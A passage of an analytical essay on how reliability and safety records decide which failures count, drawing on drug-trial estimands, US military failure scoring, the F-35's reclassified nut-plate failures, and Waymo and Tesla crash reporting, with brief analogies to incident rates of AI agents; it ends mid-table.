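Mitroiu, Oude Rengerink and colleagues (2020), in *A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation*, looked at which strategies companies used before the new rules. They took 34 of EMA's guidelines for particular diseases, found the most recently approved new drug for each as of November 2017, and read the company's trial documents and the regulators' questions. None of the guidelines advised a hypothetical strategy, but it was the leading strategy in the company documents in 25 of the 34 cases (74%). Thirteen guidelines advised treatment policy. Companies followed that advice in nine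 of those cases, but used treatment policy alone in only four.

Companies have a motive to prefer the hypothetical strategy. If patients do worse after they stop a drug, estimating how they would have done if they had continued makes the drug look better. *The case against censoring of progression-free survival in cancer clinical trials* describes a more worrying version, in which analysts stop counting patients once toxic effects force them off a drug, and this can favour the more toxic treatment.

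But the review is weak evidence that companies chose the strategy for this reason. The trials were older than E9(R1), so nobody had written down a strategy under that name, and Mitroiu and colleagues inferred it from the statistical methods, such as copying a patient's last recorded score forward to the end of the trial. Companies usually aimed for treatment policy but lacked complete follow-up, and by filling the gaps they ended up estimating the result under a hypothetical strategy. Sixteen of the guidelines advised no strategy. The regulators' questions to companies involved a hypothetical strategy in six cases and treatment policy in two. The review also did not compare the size of the results under different strategies, which would be necessary to test the companies' motives.

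It is better evidence that poor records can determine the estimand without anyone deciding on it. The same could happen with an AI agent. Suppose agent A's bug stops the logging software, and the operator's dashboard leaves out runs with incomplete logs. The published figure then omits the five bug-related incidents and becomes 7 in 19,600, even if the operator meant to count everything. An outsider who saw only that figure could not tell whether the exclusion was deliberate.

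### Matching the figure to the decision

Someone buying agent A today, with the bug still in it, needs the treatment policy figure of 0.60 incidents per 1,000 tasks. That figure applies only if the buyer's tasks resemble those in the record. The bug affected 2% of runs, and 12.5 of every 1,000 affected runs ended in an incident. A law firm whose long messages would trigger the bug in 10% of tasks should expect about 1.6 incidents per 1,000 tasks. The firm can calculate this only if the operator publishes how many runs the bug affected and how they ended. Under a comparable ICH rule, trial reports should give the number and timing of intercurrent events in each group.

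After a successful repair, 0.36 is the better starting point for a forecast. But it is based on only seven incidents, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.74, so it doesn't show that the repaired agent will do better than 0.60. Using it also assumes that no new bug replaces the old one. If the operator fixes one such bug every quarter and introduces another, customers will keep experiencing a rate near 0.60.

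The composite figure is useful mainly to the operator. If the bug exposed private files, the operator has 400 runs to investigate and perhaps 400 customers to notify. Counting only the five incidents that somebody noticed would underestimate that work.

None of these figures is good enough to compare the models inside agents A and B. The hypothetical rate excludes the effect of one known bug but still depends on the rest of A's scaffold and on A's customers and their tasks. A fair comparison would run both models in the same scaffold on the same tasks. If testers have to drop some tasks, they should choose them by features visible before a run starts, such as message length, and drop them for both models.

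## US weapons testing: which breakdowns are charged to the system

The US military has been deciding for decades which breakdowns count against a truck, a fighter jet or a missile. Testers call the failures that count "chargeable", though some documents say "relevant" or "scoreable". A weapons test usually compares the equipment with a required figure, such as a minimum number of hours between failures, so there is often no second group that might reveal that failures were excluded one-sidedly. The result depends heavily on how the testers define a failure and who applies the definition.

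### From a breakdown to a number

Testers begin with a written definition of failure. While the equipment runs, they report each incident, noting what stopped working, when, and how the crew or mechanics got it going again. A panel then meets to classify each incident. The Army calls the meeting a scoring conference, and the Navy calls its panel a scoring board. The testers then divide the total operating time by the number of failures charged to the system. For a truck they would normally use miles instead of hours, and for a machine gun they might use rounds fired.

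The US Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR) works through an example in OPTEVFOR's *Operational Suitability Evaluation Handbook* (2022). A system runs for 500 hours and has 20 operational mission failures, meaning failures that stop it from performing an essential task. That is one every 25 hours, which sounds ample for a 10-hour mission. But if failures occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance of getting through a mission without one is

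R = e^(−t/M),

where t is the length of the mission and M is the mean time between failures. Here R is e^(−10/25), or 0.67, so one mission in three would have a failure.

*Failure Classification for Reliability Testing*, a 1978 military standard, required testers to report every failure as relevant or nonrelevant, but to use only the relevant ones when computing reliability or deciding whether to accept the equipment. Anyone with the full list can therefore recalculate reliability with different exclusions.

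The Navy also separates counting a failure from asking the manufacturer to address it. In one of the handbook's sample records, a sensor needed restarting once in 272.4 hours. The testers did not write a deficiency report because it had happened only once, but they still counted it as a mission failure. A company that calls an incident isolated may be right not to redesign its product, but under this rule the incident still counts.

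### Operators, software and other people's equipment

Military testers leave out many failures that they attribute to people. *System Failure Definition/Scoring Criteria*, an appendix to an Army specification, classifies incidents that result from abuse, accidents or improper operation as "no-test". The Navy likewise excludes damage from improper operation, intentional or not. It reasons that a reliability figure should predict how often equipment fails when used as intended.

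OPTEVFOR illustrates this with an engine whose operating checklist leaves out one of the engine's limits. An operator follows the checklist, exceeds the limit and breaks the engine. This failure does not count against reliability, because the engine was not designed to run that way, but testers may still record a deficiency in the training, the ease of use or some other part of the system. The same applies if equipment breaks in conditions it was not built for and the mission turns out to require those conditions.

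An operator's mistake can count against a system if the system's design caused it. *Scoring criteria*, from an Army specification for a trailer that carries Patriot missile equipment, makes failures "caused by human factors design" chargeable. If two identical levers sit side by side and crews keep pulling the wrong one, the failures are charged to the trailer. Similarly, a tester who accepted Amazon's explanation that misconfigured permissions caused the Kiro outage would still have to ask whether Kiro's own settings had made that mistake easy.

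Software failures are harder to classify this way. The Navy defines a software fault as an interruption of the system's operation that is not directly attributable to hardware. If a missile's navigation software freezes and the missile falls into the sea, that is a software fault and counts against reliability. If programmers had instead mistakenly written the guidance code to assume, after ten seconds, that the missile was on an unpowered path, the missile would also fall into the sea, but its software would have run without interruption. OPTEVFOR treats this as a design error and records it under effectiveness, which covers how well the system does its job.

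Most programmers would call both unstable software and wrongly designed software buggy, but the Navy separates them because they need different repairs. Either can be recorded as a deficiency. The distinction would work badly for measuring an AI agent's safety, because an agent that deletes the wrong folder usually keeps running. A reliability figure based on the Navy's definition would include the agent's crashes but omit most of the incidents that customers worry about, and customers would have to read the effectiveness results to find those.

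Even telling hardware failures from software faults can be difficult, so the handbook gives a rule of thumb. If the crew restored the system by working on the hardware, such as by replacing a part, testers should consider calling it a hardware failure. Otherwise, they should consider calling it a software fault. The rule is quick to apply but can misidentify the cause. For example, testers would probably record an overheated circuit that recovers after a restart as a software fault.

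Testers normally report hardware and software failures separately because they tend to occur at different rates. This is useful to engineers but can mislead a casual reader. If 8 of the 20 failures in the Navy's example were hardware and 12 were software, the system would have a hardware failure every 62.5 hours and a software failure about every 42. Either figure alone makes the system look much more reliable than it is, since the crew would still lose it every 25 hours on average.

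The US government often buys some components and supplies them to the manufacturer for installation. *F-35 JSF*, a 2014 report on the fighter by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), describes two measures that treat failures of these parts differently. The measure in the contract excludes failures of this government-furnished equipment, because the contractor should not be held responsible for them. The other measure counts every failure that makes the aircraft unsafe to fly or unable to complete a mission, because a dead radio causes the pilot the same problem whoever bought it.

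A system can also stand idle because something else it depends on has broken. OPTEVFOR has testers treat such periods as neutral time when they calculate availability, the share of time that equipment is ready for use. Neutral time counts as neither working nor broken, so the outside failure doesn't count against the system, and the system gets no credit for hours when it could not have been tested.

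### Who does the scoring

Many people at a scoring conference have an interest in the result. The programme office wants its equipment to pass and the manufacturer wants the order, but they also know the most about why a part broke.

In October 2012 Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's test director, told the military's test agencies to score failures independently and to treat outside criteria only as guidance (DOT&E, *Independent OT&E Suitability Assessments*, 2012). Developers could still clarify the facts. According to Inside Defense's *Testing testing*, Gilmore had recently observed practices inconsistent with independent assessment, including outsiders voting on how to score failures, though he did not name the programmes involved.

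It seems sensible to let engineers help explain failures but not decide which ones count. An engineer who explains that a pump seized because of a blocked filter is helping with attribution, but the engineer's employer has a financial stake in whether that failure is excluded from the reliability figure. An operator of AI agents could do the same by letting its engineers explain each incident to a panel on which they have no vote.

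Even independent scorers need criteria that nobody can adjust to suit the results. The Navy's test teams must define failures in the evaluation plan. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning Guidance* says that testers who intend to use data from elsewhere should also state in their master plan the criteria for scoring failures in that data and how they will combine it with their own.

### Requirements that narrow the count

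A fixed definition of failure can still be lenient. The document that sets a weapon's required reliability sometimes limits which failures can count. The Navy calls this conditional scoring. OPTEVFOR quotes three such rules from real programmes. One counted failures only if they happened in flight or when somebody intended to fly. Another allowed six hours of downtime within a single mission. A third counted a repeated fault only the first time it appeared.

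Each of these rules has some merit. A fault that takes five minutes to clear on a week-long patrol may not matter much, and an engineer learns little new from the tenth appearance of a known fault. But the crew has to deal with all ten. If a system had 40 serious failures in 500 hours and a rule of this kind removed half of them, the official figure would be 25 hours between failures, while the crew would experience one every 12.5 hours on average. The crew's chance of completing a 10-hour mission without a serious failure would be 45%, not the 67% implied by the official figure.

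When a requirement sets conditions on what counts as a mission failure, the Navy keeps that requirement but also requires testers to track "essential function failures", which include everything that would have been a mission failure without the conditions. This full count becomes the critical measure, and testers base their overall judgement on it. They report the restricted count as non-critical, and only if the requirement sets a target for it. The manufacturer can therefore see whether it met the agreed terms, and users can see how often to expect failures.

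OPTEVFOR also objects to conditional scoring on statistical grounds. The formula for mission reliability assumes that failures occur at random. Excluding failures based on when they happened or how quickly the crew recovered may leave a set that is no longer random, so the formula can give the wrong answer even for the failures it includes.

The handbook describes a ship that has three chilled-water air-conditioning systems but needs only two for its missions, which leaves one as a spare. A single breakdown doesn't count as a mission failure because the ship can still do everything it has to do. A second breakdown counts if it happens before the first system is repaired.

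Suppose the second cooling unit breaks down on a cool day, when the crew is comfortable and the electronics stay within their limits. The breakdown should still count, because the equipment failed exactly as it would have in the tropics. If scorers left it out, a test held in spring would make the cooling look more reliable than the same test in August. If commanders want to know how often a breakdown ruined a mission, testers can report that separately, as some aircraft programmes do by measuring flight hours between aborted missions.

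It would be the same mistake to leave a deletion out of an AI agent's record because the customer happened to have a backup, if the record is meant to predict how often the agent deletes things.

### When a repair earns credit

Manufacturers can reasonably object that prototypes are tested to find and fix faults, and that the army will buy the repaired version.

Testers therefore distinguish demonstrated reliability, which counts every chargeable failure in the test, from adjusted or assessed reliability, an estimate that gives credit for modifications made to fix failures. Under *System Failure Definition/Scoring Criteria*, the scoring conference periodically reviews its original scores as modifications are made. It can remove a failure from the adjusted figure only if its members agree that the modification was satisfactory and would have prevented the failure or substantially reduced its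 rate.

A repair that has "substantially reduced" the rate of a failure, say by half, does not justify deleting all the past failures of that kind. For example, a radio might run for 1,000 hours in a test and have 20 chargeable failures, eight of them from a loose connector, before engineers fit a new connector.

| Treatment of the eight connector failures | Failures per 1,000 hours | Hours between failures |
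|---|---|---|
| Count all eight (demonstrated) | 20 | 50 |
| Remove all eight | 12 | 83 |
| Assume the repair prevents 70% of them | 14.4 | 69 |
| Same, but the new connector causes two new failures | 16.4 | 61 |

If the contract required 75 hours, the radio would pass only if the repair were assumed to be perfect. Agent A's lead over agent B after exclusions depends just as much on how many failures its repair prevents.

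The Navy requires specific evidence before it accepts that a problem is fixed. According to OPTEVFOR, the plan for a verification test must state the root cause of the original problem, what the programme office did to correct it, how the office demonstrated that the correction worked, and how the testers will check. Testers must also consider whether the planned operating time is long enough to show that the correction worked, particularly if the failure happened only once.

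If the radio's new connector made no difference, another 400 hours of testing would produce 3.2 connector failures on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 4%. A 400-hour test with no connector failures is therefore good evidence that the repair helped, but poor evidence that it was complete, because a connector that prevented only 70% of the failures would still pass about 38% of the time. If the original problem had occurred only once in 1,000 hours, 400 hours would be too short a test, because even a useless repair would pass two times in three.

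Merging the results from before and after a repair does not help much. Say the repaired radio has four failures of all kinds in 400 hours, or one per 100 hours. Adding this to the first test gives 24 failures in 1,400 hours, or one per 58 hours, which is not the failure rate of either the old radio or the repaired one. DOT&E advises against averaging data from different tests in this way and recommends statistical methods that can combine the data without treating the tests as a single test.

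Another shortcut is to predict a programme's future reliability by extending the curve of its past improvements. The Navy accepts such growth models for judging risk early on, provided that the programme has scheduled time for repairs, though not as a measurement of reliability. A curve that has risen for two years shows that engineers have been fixing things, but the next customer needs to know how often the current version breaks.

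Repair credit can affect who wins a contract. When the Army was choosing a replacement for many of its Humvees, it drove eight vehicles from each of three competitors for 20,000 miles, then gave each company a demonstrated and an assessed reliability score. Defense Daily's *Oshkosh JLTV Five Times More Reliable Than Lockheed* reports that the Army used the scores in estimating the cost of each bid. Oshkosh won the $6.7 billion contract. Lockheed Martin went to court, partly to question the merits of the reliability scores, which were blacked out in the public court documents.

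A separate trial with soldiers and marines indicates how much the adjustments could have mattered. In DOT&E's *JLTV FoV*, the Oshkosh vehicle averaged 7,051 miles between operational mission failures, against a requirement of 2,400. Lockheed's averaged 1,271 and AM General's 526. Lockheed would have needed repairs that eliminated 47% of its failures to meet the requirement and 82% to match Oshkosh. Crediting repairs with that much improvement would be hard to justify without another test. In a closer contest, generous credit for one or two repairs could easily have changed the ranking.

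### The F-35's "design controllable" failures

The F-35 shows how reclassifying the causes of failures can change a reliability figure. The aircraft's programme tracked several measures of reliability, but Lockheed Martin's contract specification included only one, the mean flight hours between "design controllable" failures. These are failures due to design flaws for which the contractor is responsible, such as a part that cannot withstand normal loads. The measure excludes failures "induced" by improper maintenance and failures of government-furnished equipment.

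By August 2014, the contract measure looked much better than the others. The table, based on *F-35 JSF*, shows each measure as a percentage of the interim goal for that stage of development.

| Mean flight hours between | F-35A | F-35B | F-35C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design controllable failures | 95% | 130% | 150% |
| Critical failures | 55% | 87% | 90% |
| Removals of parts | 65% | 58% | 59% |
| Unscheduled maintenance events | 57% | 87% | 93% |

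By November 2013 the programme had stopped reporting progress towards the goals for every measure except the contractual one, so DOT&E had to reconstruct the other goals itself to make the comparison.

Part of the explanation was that in June 2013 the programme moved nut-plate failures from the "inherent" category to the "induced" one, which took them out of the contract measure. Nut plates are small fittings, glued to the airframe, that hold the bolts of removable panels. A plate can come unstuck when a mechanic tightens a bolt, and this was one of the most common failures on the aircraft.

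When a nut plate regularly comes off during routine work such as tightening bolts, weak glue is a simpler explanation than rough handling. Blaming the mechanics is still defensible, because the plates often failed while somebody was working on them and a mechanic may have used too much force. DOT&E concedes that such cases can be a matter of judgement. If a mechanic bumps a sound component with a tool and breaks it, either the mechanic was too rough or the component was too delicate for ordinary service.

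The F-35A's maintenance records suggest that the change may have gone beyond nut plates. In September 2012 they showed twice as many inherent failures as induced ones, and inherent failures remained well ahead every month through May 2013. In June there were more than twice as many induced failures as inherent ones, and induced failures stayed far ahead from then on. To use invented figures, if there were 300 failures in 600 flight hours and the number counted as inherent fell from 200 to 100, the average time between inherent failures would double from three hours to six, even though the aircraft broke down just as often.

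DOT&E says only that the reversal "suggests" that different scoring may have raised the contract measure. It also mentions both real improvements in reliability and poor training, which could have led mechanics to cause more damage. These may well have contributed, but they would normally take effect over many months, and it is hard to see how they could reverse the ratio across a whole fleet in one month.

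The size of the effect is much less certain. DOT&E reports that the contract measure improved more than any other between May 2013 and August 2014. But from August 2013 to August 2014, the F-35A's flight hours between design controllable failures, the contract measure, rose 43%, from 2.8 to 4.0, while its hours between critical failures rose 82%, from 4.5 to 8.2. The August 2013 figures covered June to August, so they already reflected the new treatment of nut plates, and the reclassification cannot explain later growth. Monthly results also varied widely. The evidence supports a one-off jump in the contract measure, of unknown size, on top of some real improvement.

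A second practice inflated several of the measures. When engineers redesigned an unreliable part, the programme stopped counting failures of the old version, because the finished aircraft would not have it. But most of the fleet still flew with the old part, and the programme counted all the flight hours. In September 2014, about 30 of nearly 100 aircraft had an improved actuator for the horizontal tail. DOT&E calculated that the actuator's reported reliability could be up to three times as high as it would be with every failure counted.

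The factor of three comes from dividing the whole fleet's flight hours by the failures of the new part alone. If 100 aircraft each fly 100 hours, 30 of them with the new part, and both versions fail once per 1,000 hours, there will be ten failures, three of them on aircraft with the new part. Dividing all 10,000 hours by those three failures gives 3,333 hours between failures, even though the new part is no more reliable than the old one. Dividing the 3,000 hours flown with the new part by three gives the correct figure, 1,000. One actuator has little effect on the reliability of a whole aircraft, but the programme was replacing many parts at once, and DOT&E thought the combined effect might be significant.

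The programme already had a sounder way of discounting early failures. From May 2013 it based its reliability figures on the latest three months instead of the aircraft's whole history. This drops both the old failures and the flight hours in which they occurred, so a repair improves the figure only if the aircraft then break down less often. But three months of flying by a small fleet gives erratic results.

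*Not Ready for Prime Time*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), asserts that the programme relabelled the nut-plate failures to avoid counting design flaws against one of Lockheed's contract measures. DOT&E's report does not attribute a motive, and the records it describes cannot establish one, because a programme office that sincerely believed its mechanics were too rough would have produced the same numbers.

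The contract measure was a poor guide to the aircraft's performance in service. The F-35A reached 75,000 flight hours in July 2018, by which point its designers were supposed to have met their reliability targets, but DOT&E found that it was still below its operational thresholds.

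## Self-driving cars: crash counts that ignore fault and counts that depend on it

The F-35's contract measure counted only the failures the contractor was responsible for. Self-driving cars raise a similar question of whether a crash should count against a car that was waiting at a red light when another driver hit it. These cars have the longest public safety record of any software that acts on its own. The leading operator in the United States is Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. Tesla's best-known systems assist a driver who must keep watching the road.

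### The US order on crash reports

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

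A company must report a crash within five days if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, and companies must report most less serious crashes monthly.

None of these conditions depends on fault. The definition of a crash includes cases where the car touched nothing, if it contributed to a collision or somebody alleges that it did. The deadline is counted from the day the company hears of the crash, whether or not it has verified the facts. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school. Waymo told NHTSA that day and, according to the agency, filed the required report on 28 January. It would have had to file that report whether the child had run into the road or the car had failed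 to brake.

The rule for crashes with the least damage comes closest to depending on fault. If the damage is likely to be $1,000 or less, a company reports the crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object. If another car hits a robotaxi and leaves a $600 dent, the crash is no longer counted. The previous version of the rule required reports of all crashes involving automated driving systems, so the number of minor crashes reported should have dropped in June 2025 even if the cars drove exactly as before.

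NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains why the agency could not rely on its older reporting system, under which manufacturers reported deaths only when a third party made a claim or alleged a defect. The agency is looking for defects that nobody has identified yet, so it needs crash reports before anyone has determined the cause.

Under the order, a crash is reportable if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over. Suppose a Level 2 system steers towards a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel one second before impact, switching the system off. A rule that counted only systems running at the moment of impact would treat this as an ordinary crash by a human driver. The order also counts failed attempts to switch a system on during those 30 seconds.

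The window will include some crashes unrelated to the system. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers a third of a mile in 30 seconds. If drivers switch the system off once every ten miles, the window adds about 3% to the distance over which a crash can count. Unrelated crashes should therefore add only a few per cent to the total, unless the moments after a handover are unusually dangerous, in which case the handover itself may contribute to the crashes.

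The order doesn't require fleet mileage, so it isn't possible to calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Tesla accounts for most of the Level 2 reports, but attributes this more to the size of its fleet than to its risk per mile. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential, including the narrative and the software version, so outsiders may be able to count a crash but not judge what caused it.

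### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage, which makes it possible to calculate a crash rate. Its latest comparison, announced in September 2026, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The human baseline comes from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The table shows the expected number of crashes for human drivers over the same distance. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals are calculated from those counts and treat the human figure as exact.

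| Crashes with | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The method comes from a peer-reviewed paper covering 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. That paper found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to Waymo. With almost five times the mileage, the figures are now 93% and 96%.

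Waymo excludes from its count some crashes that it reports to the regulator, namely those in which its car touched nothing or was parked in a valid space. Both exclusions lower the count, but they are reasonable because police data on human drivers don't count an untouched or parked car as a crashed vehicle either.

Unreported crashes make it harder to compare Waymo with human drivers. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and the true figure may differ from city to city. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably makes its results in those categories look slightly worse than they should.

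Comparing the number of a fleet's vehicles that crash with the number of human crashes can inflate the fleet's apparent crash rate, because one crash can involve two vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that collides with somebody else's car after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its fleet and human drivers. Nationally, there are 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

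The baseline has other weaknesses. It includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober person in a new car. Waymo can't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. These problems affect how far the results apply to other drivers and places, and they would remain even if Waymo counted only the crashes it caused.

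### Insurance claims and the question of liability

Waymo doesn't publish a judgement of fault for each crash because it considers fault a legal question. The reinsurance company Swiss Re has worked with Waymo on a measure that comes closer to measuring fault. It counts third-party liability claims, in which people seek compensation from whoever they hold responsible for their losses. If a van hits a stationary Waymo from behind, the van's insurer will usually have to pay.

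In an early study covering 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a later study covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, it had 86% and 90% fewer, respectively.

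A claims rate is the better measure for an insurer setting a premium, or for anyone who wants to know how often a car's errors harm other people. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis will care more about how often they are in crashes that hurt somebody.

The measures can also rank cars differently. If a robotaxi braked hard for shadows, drivers behind it would keep running into it, and their insurers would usually pay because those drivers were following too closely. The robotaxi's claims record would look excellent while its crash record got worse. The crash record would be the misleading one if, for example, a careful robotaxi worked mainly on streets full of reckless drivers and the baseline did not reflect that.

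| Event | Reportable to NHTSA | In Waymo's injury rate | Liability claim against Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver hits a Waymo from behind and goes to hospital | Yes | Yes | Unlikely to succeed |
| A Waymo swerves, touching nothing, and two other cars collide, sending someone to hospital | Yes | No | Possible |
| A driver hits a validly parked Waymo and goes to hospital | Yes, if the system is engaged | No | Unlikely to succeed |
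| A Waymo passes a stopped school bus and hits nothing | No | No | No |

Claims data can be incomplete, because a person with a small scratch may not bother to file a claim. Recent claims figures are also less certain than recent crash counts, because insurers can take a long time to settle who was liable. The agreement between the two measures is useful because they have different weaknesses. Generous decisions about liability can't explain the 82% reduction in injury crashes, since that count ignores liability, and the difficulties with police data don't affect the insurance study.

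### Tesla's five-second window

Tesla's vehicle safety reports compare crashes per mile in cars using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, with a US average. Tesla counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if an airbag or similar restraint deployed and Autopilot was either on at impact or switched off less than five seconds earlier. Tesla doesn't remove crashes that other drivers caused, so its count ignores fault too.

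Tesla has described the five-second rule as conservative. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 480 feet in five seconds and more than half a mile in 30. The rule would count a crash in which the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment, but not one in which the system disengaged during a difficult merge and the driver lost control ten seconds later.

The choice of baseline probably matters more than the window. Critics object that people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, while the US average includes city streets. Suppose drivers crash 0.5 times per million miles on highways and 2 times on other roads, with or without the assistance system. If 90% of the miles driven with the system are on highways, its overall rate is 0.65 crashes per million miles. If 35% of everyone else's miles are on highways, their rate is 1.475. The system would appear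 to prevent 56% of crashes even though it prevents none.

Another criticism is that the two sides of the comparison have used different definitions of a crash. Tesla counts its own crashes by whether a restraint deployed, but the national figures it has used include crashes that police recorded for other reasons. In Waymo's baseline, for example, human drivers have 1.61 airbag crashes and 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Comparing an average driver's airbag crashes with everyone else's injury crashes would make that driver look 57% safer than average.

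Tesla has answered part of this criticism. In late 2025 it began publishing figures for its newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), that separate highways from other roads and include a comparison with Teslas driven manually. This removes much of the distortion from comparing different roads and different cars. But drivers still choose when to use the system, and they may prevent crashes by taking over. The rate describes the driver and the software together, so it can't show how safe the software would be alone.

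Tesla's reports to NHTSA can't fill the gap. If a Level 2 car hits a wall and needs towing, but no airbag deploys and nobody goes to hospital, the manufacturer doesn't have to report it. Waymo would have to report the same crash within five days.

### The school-bus recall

In August 2025 Waymo released software with a bug that made some cars drive past stopped school buses. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of what went wrong.

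Waymo's cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With both in place, a car that had stopped correctly for a school bus could classify itself as being in the way and drive on. Neither had caused this behaviour on its own.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first incident that Waymo later connected to the bug happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then went past it. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the bug and no collisions.

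NHTSA had opened an investigation in October after one reported incident. Because Waymo's system was covering about two million miles a week, the agency inferred that similar incidents were likely. In December Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, among other things, and decided to recall the software in 3,067 vehicles. Even if Waymo's cars did this less often than people, that would have been a weak reason to leave a known bug in place.

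School officials in Austin, Texas, reported at least three more incidents after the repair was complete, according to The Washington Times (2025). An incident on 12 January 2026 shows how the same kind of failure can continue even when a repair works. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo with nobody inside stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

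The immediate cause here was a person's mistake, and the August bug may have had nothing to do with it. An engineer checking whether the repair worked could reasonably leave this incident out. But it belongs in Waymo's safety record, because remote assistants are part of the service and the software did not confidently identify a bus that it should have recognised. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, but calculating a human rate would require knowing how many drivers faced stopped buses and waited.

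In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, on 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The period after the fix was much longer than the period before it, so this doesn't prove that the fix failed. At two million miles a week, Waymo drove roughly 18 million miles between the middle of September and the end of the repair. In the first half of 2026 it drove about 90 million in the cities it was already reporting on. Even if the repair prevented three-quarters of incidents per mile, there would still have been more in those six months than in the nine weeks before it was finished.

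Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the software fix, so the fix did not end the problem. Outsiders cannot tell how much it helped because the total number of incidents is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but a citation is issued only if someone in authority notices the violation and acts on it. The first known incident in September 2025 produced no citation, and Waymo found it only by monitoring its own cars.

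A second group of recalls concerns closed roads. In June 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis after some had passed ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had just barred the company's cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo was still working on a remedy (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). The two faults produce similar behavior but may have different causes in the software.

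Waymo removed nothing from its crash comparison after either group of recalls. It pools all its software releases, so the comparison still includes the miles and crashes from the weeks with the school-bus bug. However, a good average over several years could hide a bad recent release. Waymo argues that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that recent miles dominate the total anyway.

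Waymo's comparison didn't include the school-bus incidents because the cars hit nothing. Waymo says its cars also hit nothing in the closed-lane incidents, and the comparison would have excluded freeway crashes anyway. A record can include every crash, regardless of cause, and still miss a dangerous bug for months. Waymo's recall reports cover some of what the crash count misses, but they appear only after someone has found a defect.

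### Is it unfair to count crashes that others caused?

A driver who never makes a mistake will still be hit sometimes. If the public saw only that Waymo's cars had been in 183 injury crashes, many people would assume the cars had caused them all. The complaint that such counts are unfair is justified when a count appears alone, or next to a figure for human drivers that includes only the crashes they caused.

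The objection to counting crashes regardless of fault is much weaker when the human baseline is counted the same way. Human drivers also get hit while waiting at red lights, and their crash rate includes those crashes. In the United States, a police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles on average. If exactly one vehicle is at fault in each crash, about 56% of crashed vehicles caused their crash. A driver who caused no crashes but was hit as often as everyone else would therefore have a crash rate about 56% below average.

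Such a driver could never reach zero crashes, but would have far fewer than average. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is larger than the reduction such a driver would achieve. The comparison is rough because the national figure of 1.8 covers all police-reported crashes, most of which injure nobody. But it suggests that Waymo's cars also avoid many crashes that other people's mistakes would have caused, which a count limited to crashes that were Waymo's fault would not show.

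Breaking the crashes down by type makes the argument more precise. These are the figures for crashes with any reported injury:

| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
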